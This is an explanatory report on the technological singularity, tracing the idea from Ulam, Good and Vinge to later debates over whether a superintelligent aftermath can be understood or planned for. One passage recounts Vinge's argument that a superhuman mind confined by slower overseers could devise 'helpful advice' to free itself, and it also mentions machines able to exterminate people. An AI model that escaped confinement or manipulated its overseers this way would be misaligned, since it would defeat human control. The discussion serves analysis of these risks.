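# The technological singularity: whether superintelligence makes the future incomprehensible, and the case for preparing for gradual change

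## What "singularity" means and which claim is in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when minds far more capable than human ones emerge and begin to set the course of events. These minds might be computers or people whose abilities technology has greatly enhanced. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Much of the dispute is about whether people living before the singularity can understand or predict what comes after it. If they can't, it is hard to see how they could prepare. If they can, even partly, the speed of the change matters a great deal, because people would have time to learn if it took decades rather than a weekend.

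A *superintelligence* is an artificial or enhanced mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In this report, unqualified *singularity* means the transition to a world in which superintelligence sets the course of events. The *aftermath* is the state of the world once that transition is over. The word "singularity" had other meanings before this one and has gained several since.

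### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it has no value, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The function |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, is finite everywhere, but its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the slope is undefined. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, no longer gives usable answers. Around that centre lies the event horizon, a boundary that no light or other signal crosses outwards, so an observer outside cannot see what happens within. Writers on technology have borrowed both the idea of rules that break down and the idea of a boundary that observers cannot see past.

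Later writers trace the use of "singularity" for human history to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, who had helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. Ulam paraphrases the conversation and does not say which of them chose the word. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so settles towards none, but Ulam does not indicate whether either man had that meaning in mind.

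The passage does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann (1955) did not mention them either when he observed, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, that even smaller technological changes than those then on the way "profoundly transform political and social relationships". He was writing there about technology in general.

The British statistician I. J. Good made the connection with machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. He opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper is about the brain, meaning and the recall of information, and only about four pages cover ultraintelligent machines and their value. The paper is famous for a short argument based on Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity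 of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

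An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which machines design better machines, faster each time. Good's argument is about capability and does not settle whether humans could understand what the machines were doing.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, took that further step in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. For him, the singularity was the moment when people have to throw out their existing models because "a new reality rules", and he saw four ways to reach it. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; the links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The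 first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years on hardware's steady improvement. He knew that enthusiasts had been making similar forecasts for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good but differed from each. He thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He thought Good had recognized the runaway growth of intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, including that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

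Vinge also had to explain more than once that he did not mean that anything would necessarily go to infinity. In a talk, Vinge (2005) said that he took from mathematics the loss of some regularity, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is intrinsically harder to know. But the misunderstanding has lasted. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg complains that the word has led people to assume that some quantity must literally become infinite, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

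### Several claims under one name

By 1998 the word was in wide use and people were talking past each other. To get Vinge's idea examined critically, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on an email list (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three separate things, which he called verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. Verticality is technological change so fast that a graph of progress against time looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the arrival of minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond a certain point people know little about the future and have no way of knowing more. Vinge seemed to believe all three,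 and Bostrom asked which of them belonged to the definition. If change became very fast and superintelligence arrived, but the results were predictable, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling.

In his replies, Vinge partly clarified what he meant by "singularity". He treated verticality as a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, and said that a "wall" or "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted the word to convey. He reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for some years more, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called the second point the mild form of his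 claim. He still intuitively favoured a strong version, in which superhuman minds would be unknowable, but admitted he had no decisive argument for it.

In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the email list that September, Vinge (1998) insisted that the two points did not specify or restrict what form the future world would take. Hanson then gave up. He replied that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had a concept specific enough to keep a discussion coherent.

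Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, offered another classification of views on the singularity in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supported his work. He identified three schools of thought and, for each, distinguished a core claim from a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
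|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past and be weirder than most science fiction | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one would have to be at least as intelligent, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
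| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop of positive feedback | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superhuman levels before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. In it, a forecaster extends the historical trend in computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what the world will look like in 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, the forecaster cannot know this, because the forecast would require outguessing a superhuman mind. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is true, the trend line is wrong, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors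 instead of human neurons. Two people who both say they believe in the singularity may therefore hold incompatible views.

The two classifications match fairly well. The event horizon is the same idea as Bostrom's unpredictability, and the intelligence explosion is a mechanism that would produce his superintelligence. Accelerating change fits verticality more loosely, since a smooth exponential curve can become very steep without turning vertical at any particular moment. Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature, some of which conflict. In one, the singularity is the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow. He also found three main groupings and credited Bostrom with noticing them first.

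Of these claims, unpredictability is the one that determines whether planning for the aftermath makes sense. This claim, called the *incomprehensibility claim* from here on, is that people before the transition cannot understand or predict the aftermath. The definition includes both understanding and prediction because proponents move between them. Vinge writes mostly about what people could understand, and Yudkowsky's summary about what they could predict. In its *strong form*, the claim is that nothing useful about the aftermath can be known. In its *mild form*, the claim is that the aftermath is qualitatively harder to understand than past change was, which leaves room for some knowledge. A person can expect superintelligence soon and still reject the strong form.

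### Sudden, gradual or not at all

How long the transition takes is a separate question from whether anyone can understand its result. Vinge expected the transition to happen "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but neither of his two points from 1998 is about speed.

A *sudden transition*, which many writers call a hard takeoff, reaches superintelligence in hours to months, too fast for institutions to respond. A *gradual transition*, or soft takeoff, takes years or decades, which leaves time to observe and correct. Authors draw the boundary differently. Vinge put a hard takeoff at perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and said a soft one would take years and people might dispute exactly when it began and ended. Sandberg's scale has four steps, from fastest to slowest: the speed at which computers operate, the pace of hardware development, the pace of human life, and the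 pace of history.

Whether the change looks gradual or sudden also depends on the starting point. Bostrom returned to the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, he asked how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human level to one that is radically superintelligent. He placed a "crossover" somewhere in that interval, after which the machine does most of the work of improving itself. The interval excludes any decades of slow progress before human level, so the same history could look gradual to somebody counting from the first computers and sudden to somebody counting from the first human-level machine.

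In the message of September 1998, Vinge distinguished three cases "for planning purposes", which were no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He counted a singularity that nobody could recognise as no singularity, which is sensible because a planner could hardly act on it. This report uses *no-singularity scenario* more narrowly, to mean a future in which superintelligence never arrives. Vinge thought this might happen if programmers never found a way to manage very complex software. The effectiveness of a system might then grow only with the logarithm of its hardware's power, though he did not assert this as a law. Each tenfold increase in power would add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, even though it required a much larger absolute increase than the one before.

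He also ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first, and no singularity, because of the software problem, second. Amplifying human intelligence tied for third with a slow merging of people and machines into something like a single organism, which he thought would probably be a very gentle takeoff. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference had said this last version had already happened centuries ago.

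Under Vinge's division, the advice to "prepare for gradual change" can mean two things. It can mean preparing for a world in which superintelligence never arrives and technology keeps improving, or levels off, under human direction. It can also mean preparing for a world in which superintelligence arrives over years or decades. Without superintelligence, humans remain the most capable planners indefinitely and can leave much for later generations to fix. In a gradual transition to superintelligence, they have a limited time to notice what is happening and correct it before something more capable than they are sets the course. An argument for gradualism may work for one of these worlds and fail for the other, so it helps to know which one its advocate has in mind.

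The literature contains five positions on what follows from all this. They are not all rivals, and some writers hold more than one.

1. People cannot understand a world that superhuman minds have made, or can understand it far less well than they have understood any earlier change.
2. Because nobody can understand the aftermath, nobody can plan for it, and effort spent on trying is wasted.
3. Important parts of the aftermath can be foreseen, even by minds much weaker than those that will shape it.
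4. Preparation should concentrate on a gradual course of events, where it has the best chance of doing good.
5. People should stop trying to fix the outcome and should choose sound ways of making decisions, which can deal with the future as it comes.

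## The case that a superhuman future cannot be understood

Vinge did more than anyone to argue that people cannot understand a world run by superhuman minds, and he gave several reasons. He also acknowledged the limits of these reasons. In his 1993 paper, he asked what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived, or a day or two after, and answered that he had "only analogies to point to". Other writers have made an argument about prediction that has the form of a proof, but it establishes less than people sometimes conclude from it.

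### Goldfish, chimpanzees and insects

The best-known analogy compares people with goldfish. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. A goldfish has no concept of a question or an audience, and neither more facts nor more time watching would give it one. If people are to superhuman minds as goldfish are to people, some features of a superhuman world will remain beyond human understanding however long people study them.

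Vinge expected such a large gap because each kind of mind finds solutions in its own way. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because they have to try things out in the world. Humans can try out a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials even faster would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the lower animals. In the interview with Orban, he added that palaeolithic hunters must already have seemed unnaturally quick and adaptable to the animals around them.

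This reasoning is more directly about speed than about understanding. A change can be too fast to follow and still make sense to anyone who later has time to study it. In 1998 Vinge used the same sequence, from natural selection to human thought to fast machines, to explain why progress might look almost vertical on a graph, which is a different claim from saying that it can't be understood.

The strength of the analogy also depends on the choice of animal. In the email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge said the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". A chimpanzee that lives among people learns who feeds it, who is angry and which door leads outside, so a gap of that size would leave people knowing many useful things about superhumans, while a gap the size of the goldfish's would leave them knowing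 much less. Vinge had no way of measuring the gap, and the analogy gives no basis for choosing between the two animals.

Hal Finney, another participant, thought the analogy would be weaker than it looks even with an insect. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans proves little. But evolution has given them a working model of their surroundings, and Finney asked whether that model helps them deal with people. Within its limits, it often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people without any grasp of what humans are thinking. By the same reasoning, people might predict the simple parts of a superhuman intelligence's behaviour even if its inner life remained far beyond them.

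A defender of Vinge could fairly reply that the ant's model works until somebody decides to pave over the nest, which the ant can't use the model to predict. The events an ant can't predict therefore include the ones that matter most to it. Finney's argument refutes the claim that people would know nothing, but it doesn't show that they would know the important things.

In notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still said that the rise of humans had been unknowable to the animals that came before, but he now thought the Cambrian explosion was a closer precedent for the singularity. Many new kinds of complex life emerged in that period, over some millions of years, roughly 500 million years ago. If the comparison holds, superhuman minds would be hard to understand as much because of their variety as because of their superiority. There might be many kinds, unlike one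 another, unless the earliest prevented the rest from developing.

### A dog's mind run faster

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind of human quality that runs much faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind, which differs from a human one in more than speed. He used the distinction to show why people who feel they can picture a superintelligence are misled, since they are usually picturing a very quick and well-informed person.

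Even weak superhumanity would be formidable. Vinge brought it up while arguing against Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology who had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before anyone used them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the readers could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, five years for the prisoners would be less than three minutes for the masters.

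The guards might fail to keep up with such a prisoner, but with a complete record of its thoughts and enough time, they could follow every step. Vinge made a similar point in the 1998 discussion about *uploads*, human minds copied into computers. He wrote that a sped-up upload would look superhuman from outside, but the person inside would not become much greater, and even immortality would only take that person as far as the original design allowed.

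To show the limits of speed, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of dog's life would add up to any human insight. He plainly thought it would not, though the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. People overlook that rewiring when they imagine a superintelligence as a genius who thinks faster. Vinge thought most speculation made this mistake, and that the best guesses about the aftermath of the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, in which minds are better than human ones as well as faster. He admitted it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

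The dog example is a good reason to distrust familiar pictures of superintelligence, because being able to imagine faster people doesn't mean we can imagine better minds. But it doesn't show that there is a level above humans as humans are above dogs. A mind that can use language and reason about reasoning may have already crossed the only boundary of that kind, and any further improvement may just be more speed, memory and skill. Comparing humans with dogs can't settle this, because dogs haven't crossed that boundary.

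Speed alone could still prevent understanding in practice. One contributor to an email exchange headed *Re: The Singularity* expected superintelligences to be bigger and faster than people but understandable, both in principle and eventually in detail. The contributor conceded that the detailed understanding might be out of date when it came, and compared the problem to using an 8086, an early Intel processor, to decrypt keys that a far more advanced chip generates and changes every day. Outdated understanding is little better than none for someone who has to act on it.

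### Selves that merge and divide

Vinge also based an argument on a guess about how superhuman minds would communicate. People exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which carry far less information per second than moves within a brain. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some of them vastly higher. At high enough rates, the boundary between two minds would begin to lose its meaning. Minds could copy parts of themselves, merge with others, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

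Vinge thought this would undermine the terms in which people describe any society. A contract needs two parties who will still exist when it falls due, and an election needs a way of counting voters. Punishment makes sense only if whoever is punished is the one who committed the offence. He even said that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. In his view, the strangeness would remain even if everything went well, because it would come from the nature of the new minds rather than from any hostility.

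Vinge drew a fuller picture in a short essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, which he attached to his 1998 replies as one "possible flavor of unknowability". It describes a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities and connections keep changing. His models were bacteria, which pass genes to one another across very different types, and business corporations, whose knowledge often outlives their failure. A very large mind might form to work on an extremely complex problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for jobs that needed mobility. Losing a competition need not mean dying, because the loser's knowledge would go into the next solution.

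Even a person who only wanted to live forever would face the same problem. Vinge argued that a mind of fixed capacity would start to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To avoid that, it would have to grow, and once it had grown enough, it might feel little kinship with the person it used to be.

Oddly, this argument describes the aftermath in some detail to show that nobody can understand it. Its main support is Vinge's guess about shared minds, and if that guess is right, people already know an important fact about the aftermath. Vinge expected some ethical notions to survive. He saw hints of them in a rule he attributed to Good, that one should treat one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself, and in the possibility of telling self from others by how much information flows between them. He also thought that knowledge, memory and thought need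 never be lost. The argument does support the claim that familiar moral and political words would fit the aftermath badly. That is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to say what a good aftermath would be, but it is far from showing that nobody can know anything about it.

Damien Sullivan, who also took part in the Finney and colleagues discussion, thought that much of what Vinge described had already happened. Companies merge, split and recycle their parts, and together they build things such as the Boeing 747, which people say no single person fully understands. Whether a world is comprehensible can also depend on what one wants to know about it. Sullivan wrote that if human beings dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities, a science-fiction author might find no story to tell about it, while an economist might notice only a modest increase in national output.

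### The opaque wall

Vinge was such an author, and he offered his colleagues' experience as evidence. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do, and he reported in 1993 that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman beings millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now showed the unknowable arriving soon. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to superhuman beings, and by the 1990s even an empire within one solar system seemed to. A civilization able to build one would probably have built superhuman minds first, so a plot in which human captains and emperors make the decisions would no longer be believable.

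This is the only one of Vinge's arguments based on something people had tried and failed to do. He predicted that other creative fields would face the same difficulty, and said he had heard thoughtful comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once technology could routinely produce anything visible.

Fiction is an unusual test, however. A novelist has to imagine the future from the inside, because a novel needs characters whose motives readers can share and whose next move is at least plausible. A town that wants to know whether it will need more electricity doesn't have to do this. The wall was also incomplete, since Vinge went on writing about superhumans. He said he designed the universe of his "Zones" novels, including *A Fire Upon the Deep*, so that he could play with the different possibilities. In the 1998 discussion he said he enjoyed speculating about the world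 after the transition, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

### The argument from prediction

An analogy can always be challenged on the ground that the two cases differ, so the argument would be considerably stronger if the same conclusion followed from the definition of superintelligence. Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, a person would have to play chess at its level. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong extends this point to every kind of choice. The argument runs as follows.

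1. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would choose could make the same choices, by asking what it would do in each situation and then doing that.
2. Anyone who could make all the same choices would match the superintelligence in intelligence.
3. By definition, no ordinary human matches a superintelligence.
4. Therefore no ordinary human can always predict what a superintelligence would choose.

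The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy stated the argument more formally in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He concluded that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to pursue its objectives, even if they know those objectives. His proof is also by contradiction. A person who could make such predictions would be as intelligent as the system, but the system is assumed to be smarter.

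The argument is valid, and its premises are reasonable if they are limited to predictions that people reach by their own reasoning. If a superintelligence showed someone its plans, that person could predict what it would do next without being clever.

The argument shows that a person cannot always predict a superintelligence's choices, which means that the person's prediction would be wrong in at least one situation. It doesn't show that the predictions would be wrong in most situations. The conclusion would still hold if a person predicted correctly 99 times in 100.

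At least some of the person's errors must also affect results. If the errors all concerned trivial choices, such as which of two equally good routes to take, the person could do just as well as the superintelligence by acting on the predictions, and the contradiction would return. In chess, the errors that matter would involve winning moves that a weaker player would not have found. This is a reason for caution, because people would fail to predict some of the cases where a superintelligence was doing something better than they could have done.

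People can still predict results. A beginner playing Deep Blue can't predict its twentieth move but can be nearly certain of losing, and Deep Blue's superior skill is the reason for both. The LessWrong entry makes the general point that if people can predict a superintelligence's goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if they don't know how. This argument doesn't address how anyone could learn those goals.

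It also allows for probabilities. The strong form of the incomprehensibility claim would have to exclude even those, as one participant in the Extropians' discussions tried to do. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) quoted this participant, Dan C., who held that it was impossible to assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson replied that Dan probably wouldn't know how to work out a black hole's temperature either, but his not knowing didn't make it impossible for everyone else. Dan's position would make all forecasts of the aftermath equally worthless, but it doesn't follow from the four steps above. A chess player who can't name an opponent's next move can still judge some moves much likelier than others.

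Finally, predicting a choice is different from understanding it. Many people can follow a mathematical proof they could never have found, and an amateur can often see after the game why a grandmaster's move was good. The argument from prediction therefore does not rule out a future in which events keep surprising people but they understand them perfectly well afterwards.

### Popper's version without superintelligence

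The argument from prediction applies just as well to a pupil trying to anticipate a better chess player, so it doesn't depend on any special property of superhuman minds. A similar argument applies to humanity as a whole.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) made that related argument in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the doctrine that history obeys laws which allow social scientists to forecast its course. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The second premise is a matter of logic, because people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Anyone who could state next century's physics in full would already know it. Popper held that no scientific predictor, whether a person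 or a machine, could predict its own future results.

He accepted that social scientists could make some kinds of predictions. An economist, for instance, could predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. But he rejected prophecy about the whole course of history, to the extent that new knowledge may alter it.

If Popper was right, the inability to foresee future discoveries is nothing new. In the exchange *Re: The Singularity*, the contributor who thought superintelligences would be understandable likewise noted that people in 1798 couldn't predict what 1898 would be like, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. But Benjamin Franklin had thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. People in the past didn't know most of what was coming but were right about a few parts of it, and they still made plans.

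For Popper, ignorance of a discovery ends when somebody makes it. The new knowledge then goes into textbooks, and students who could never have produced it learn it in a term. Superintelligence might only speed this up, producing more discoveries each year than anyone could absorb. Vinge adds a further claim, illustrated by the goldfish analogy, that people would be unable to understand some discoveries even after superhuman minds had made them and done their best to explain them. Only this claim would make the aftermath different in kind from every earlier future, and neither Popper's argument nor the argument from prediction supports it. It depends on the analogies and on Vinge's picture of superhuman minds.

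### How Vinge narrowed his claim

In 1998, Hanson gathered critics of Vinge's case, and Vinge learned that its most vulnerable part was the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, he recalled, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. The critics mostly accepted that such a machine was possible and attacked the claim of unknowability instead. Hanson thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped intelligent people from thinking beyond a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke admirers who used it that way.

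In his reply, Vinge fell back on the mild form, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, which he still considered very credible. He thought the biggest problem for the strong form was Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. On this view, humans, unlike dogs and goldfish, have already crossed the important boundary. Vinge gave some reasons he doubted this, then apologized because several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, in particular on comparing them with distributed computer systems.

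He also reported that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible. Only a small part of what goes on in a human mind is conscious, and the rest supplies ideas and hunches that the person can't explain the origin of. A superhuman mind might work the same way on a much larger scale. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human being, while a vast non-conscious part sifted and combined information. Someone could talk to it and find it much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, though neither of them might be able to say where its best ideas came from. People could then understand what superhumans wanted and decided but not how they worked things out, so the mild form would be true even though the goldfish analogy was badly misleading.

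A single useful and well-founded statement about the aftermath is enough to refute the strong form. The mild form is compatible with any number of such statements, because it only compares future changes with past ones, but for the same reason it isn't a reason to refuse to think about the future. It is also hard to test, because Vinge didn't say how to measure understandability or how much of it has to disappear before the loss counts as qualitative. And he wrote about "forms of progress", which are narrower than the whole state of the world. For example, someone may know that a new medicine cures them without knowing how it works.

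After Vinge's rewording, Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that the world of their descendants a billion years from now is very hard to envision. But he still found it radical to suggest that a change of that size could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and he wanted an argument for that speed.

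Vinge's wording changed more than his intuition did. Ten years later he told Orban that he probably favored the event horizon view more strongly than most people. But he had come to think that the point might be "moot" if the transition took years, because people would use the new technology to become more intelligent along the way. He traced this thought to a conversation at a 1982 conference with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity". Moravec told him that someone taking part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and that he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

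Moravec's remark suggests that people whose minds have grown might understand the change when they need to, but those who have not yet become more intelligent still can't see what is coming. In the 1998 email discussion, Vinge had already granted that the enhanced people might cope easily with the change, but he doubted that this would amount to the same people moving on to better things. A child is in a sense only an enhanced embryo, yet few would say that the embryo had come to understand childhood. If the people who understand the aftermath differ that much from their former selves, their understanding is little help to the people who have to prepare for it.

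In his 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that people still knew no more about what the world would be like after the singularity, because its leading players would have intelligence beyond that of humans. He thought the period leading up to it should be easier to study, and that people might now know more about that. Yet he ended the notes with a forecast about the world after the singularity. He argued that the new minds should be glad to have ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose backup", since disasters can happen to any kind of being.

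## Why some conclude that the aftermath cannot be planned for

In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which holds seminars on long-term thinking. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive soon. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he wrote that events beyond the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that this "almost by definition" makes long-term thinking impractical. He therefore spoke about futures without superintelligence, in which he thought planning more than fifty years ahead could have great practical importance.

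Vinge had just defined the singularity as an event whose aftermath nobody can imagine, and it more or less follows that nobody can plan for the aftermath. But the definition doesn't show that the arrival of superintelligence will be such an event. In 1998 he had retreated to the mild form of the incomprehensibility claim, but the comparison with a flatworm fits only the strong form.

Vinge also made at least one forecast about superintelligent machines that evening. According to Long Now's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), he expected them to keep humans as a backup, as he would argue again in 2010. The summary's writer asked him how long machines would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. "About four hours," Vinge said. He may have been joking, but anyone who believed him would have a strong reason to plan for that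 period.

### From not understanding to not planning

The *unplannability argument* leads from the incomprehensibility claim to the conclusion that planning is useless. It has four steps.

1. People before the transition cannot understand or predict the aftermath.
2. Therefore no present act has foreseeable effects on the aftermath.
3. To plan for something is to choose acts for their foreseeable effects on it.
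4. Therefore nobody can plan for the aftermath.

Step 2 follows only from the strong form of step 1, so someone who accepts only the mild form needs a separate reason to believe it. For example, parents who vaccinate a baby don't know what job she will have or who she will love, and they may find much of her adult life baffling. But they can still foresee that the vaccine makes her less likely to die of measles. They can make the decision by comparing her prospects with and without the vaccine, even though they can't picture the rest of her life.

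One such reason, *ignorance*, is that present acts will affect the aftermath, but nobody can tell which will make it better. The other, *erasure*, is that superintelligence will undo whatever people arrange, so their acts will have no lasting effects. A third argument, *delegation*, does not depend on step 2. The claim is that people might be able to shape the aftermath, but wiser minds will make better decisions about it, so people should leave those decisions to them.

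It is hard to hold all three views at once, because two of them are predictions about an aftermath that is supposed to be unknowable. The belief that everything will be swept away is one such prediction, and the more hopeful belief that wiser minds will do good is the other.

### Nobody can tell which acts would help

Vinge's 1993 paper contains a mild version of the argument from ignorance. Vinge believed nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation gives somebody a competitive advantage. But he compared the transition to an avalanche, which something small can trigger, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He added that the right nudge may not be clear. On this view, people's actions could greatly affect the outcome, but they might not know which actions would improve it.

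In an 1873 essay, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described this kind of situation as a "singular point", where an influence too small to notice can have very large results, as when a spark sets fire to a forest. When someone stands on a watershed between two valleys, the slightest deviation decides which valley they go down into, so no one can predict which it will be. A step matters more there than on the valley floor, even though the walker can't tell where it leads.

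*What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter from the futurist site Transpolitica, quotes Maxwell and defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". The chapter nevertheless ends its discussion of Maxwell with a call to act before events pass beyond human control. Its main analogy is a terrorist's nuclear bomb triggered by radioactive decay, which will predictably be devastating even though nobody can predict when it will explode. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that uncertainty about details makes action pointless, but a weaker one to someone who doesn't know which outcomes to prevent, because everybody already knows that the bomb must be stopped from exploding.

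In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom wrote that if people couldn't anticipate how anything they did now would affect the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way. This doesn't refute the claim of total unpredictability, but it is a problem for people who, like Vinge, make the claim and still care how the transition goes. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. He also said that if a slow transition came, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". He evidently believed that the speed of the transition would affect the outcome in a foreseeable direction.

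Sandberg was more worried about how the claim affects the people who believe it. He noticed that many discussions stop when somebody says that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers closing a question by calling it the will of God. He also thought seeing the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable made many people feel helpless.

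The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling found a more cheerful passivity among enthusiasts. According to Long Now's summary of his 2004 talk, *The Singularity*, he mocked them for thinking they didn't need to motivate voters or raise funds because a smooth line on a graph showed that they would soon be superhuman. Sandberg and Sterling were reporting impressions, and neither had measured how common these attitudes were. But the danger they describe is plausible, because people who are sure that the aftermath is entirely unforeseeable won't look for the parts they could foresee.

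### What a slight advantage is worth

A planner needs surprisingly little knowledge to do better than chance. Suppose someone has to choose between two acts, A and B, and one of them will turn out better for the aftermath by an amount V. If A has a 51% chance of being the better act, then choosing A instead of B gains V with a probability of 0.51 and loses V with a probability of 0.49. On average, the choice is worth

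0.51V − 0.49V = 0.02V.

If V is a million lives, choosing A saves 20,000 lives on average, even though the planner's judgement is barely better than a coin toss. More generally, if A has probability p of being the better act, choosing it is worth (2p − 1)V, which is zero only if p is exactly one half.

The result depends on the stakes being equal. If A does 5% more harm when it is the worse act than it does good when it is the better one, its average value is 0.51V − 0.49 × 1.05V, or about −0.0045V, and B becomes the better choice. Such a small advantage is easily reversed, so a sensible planner would look for acts with a larger one. But even in this case the planner still has a reason to choose one act over the other, because B is better on average.

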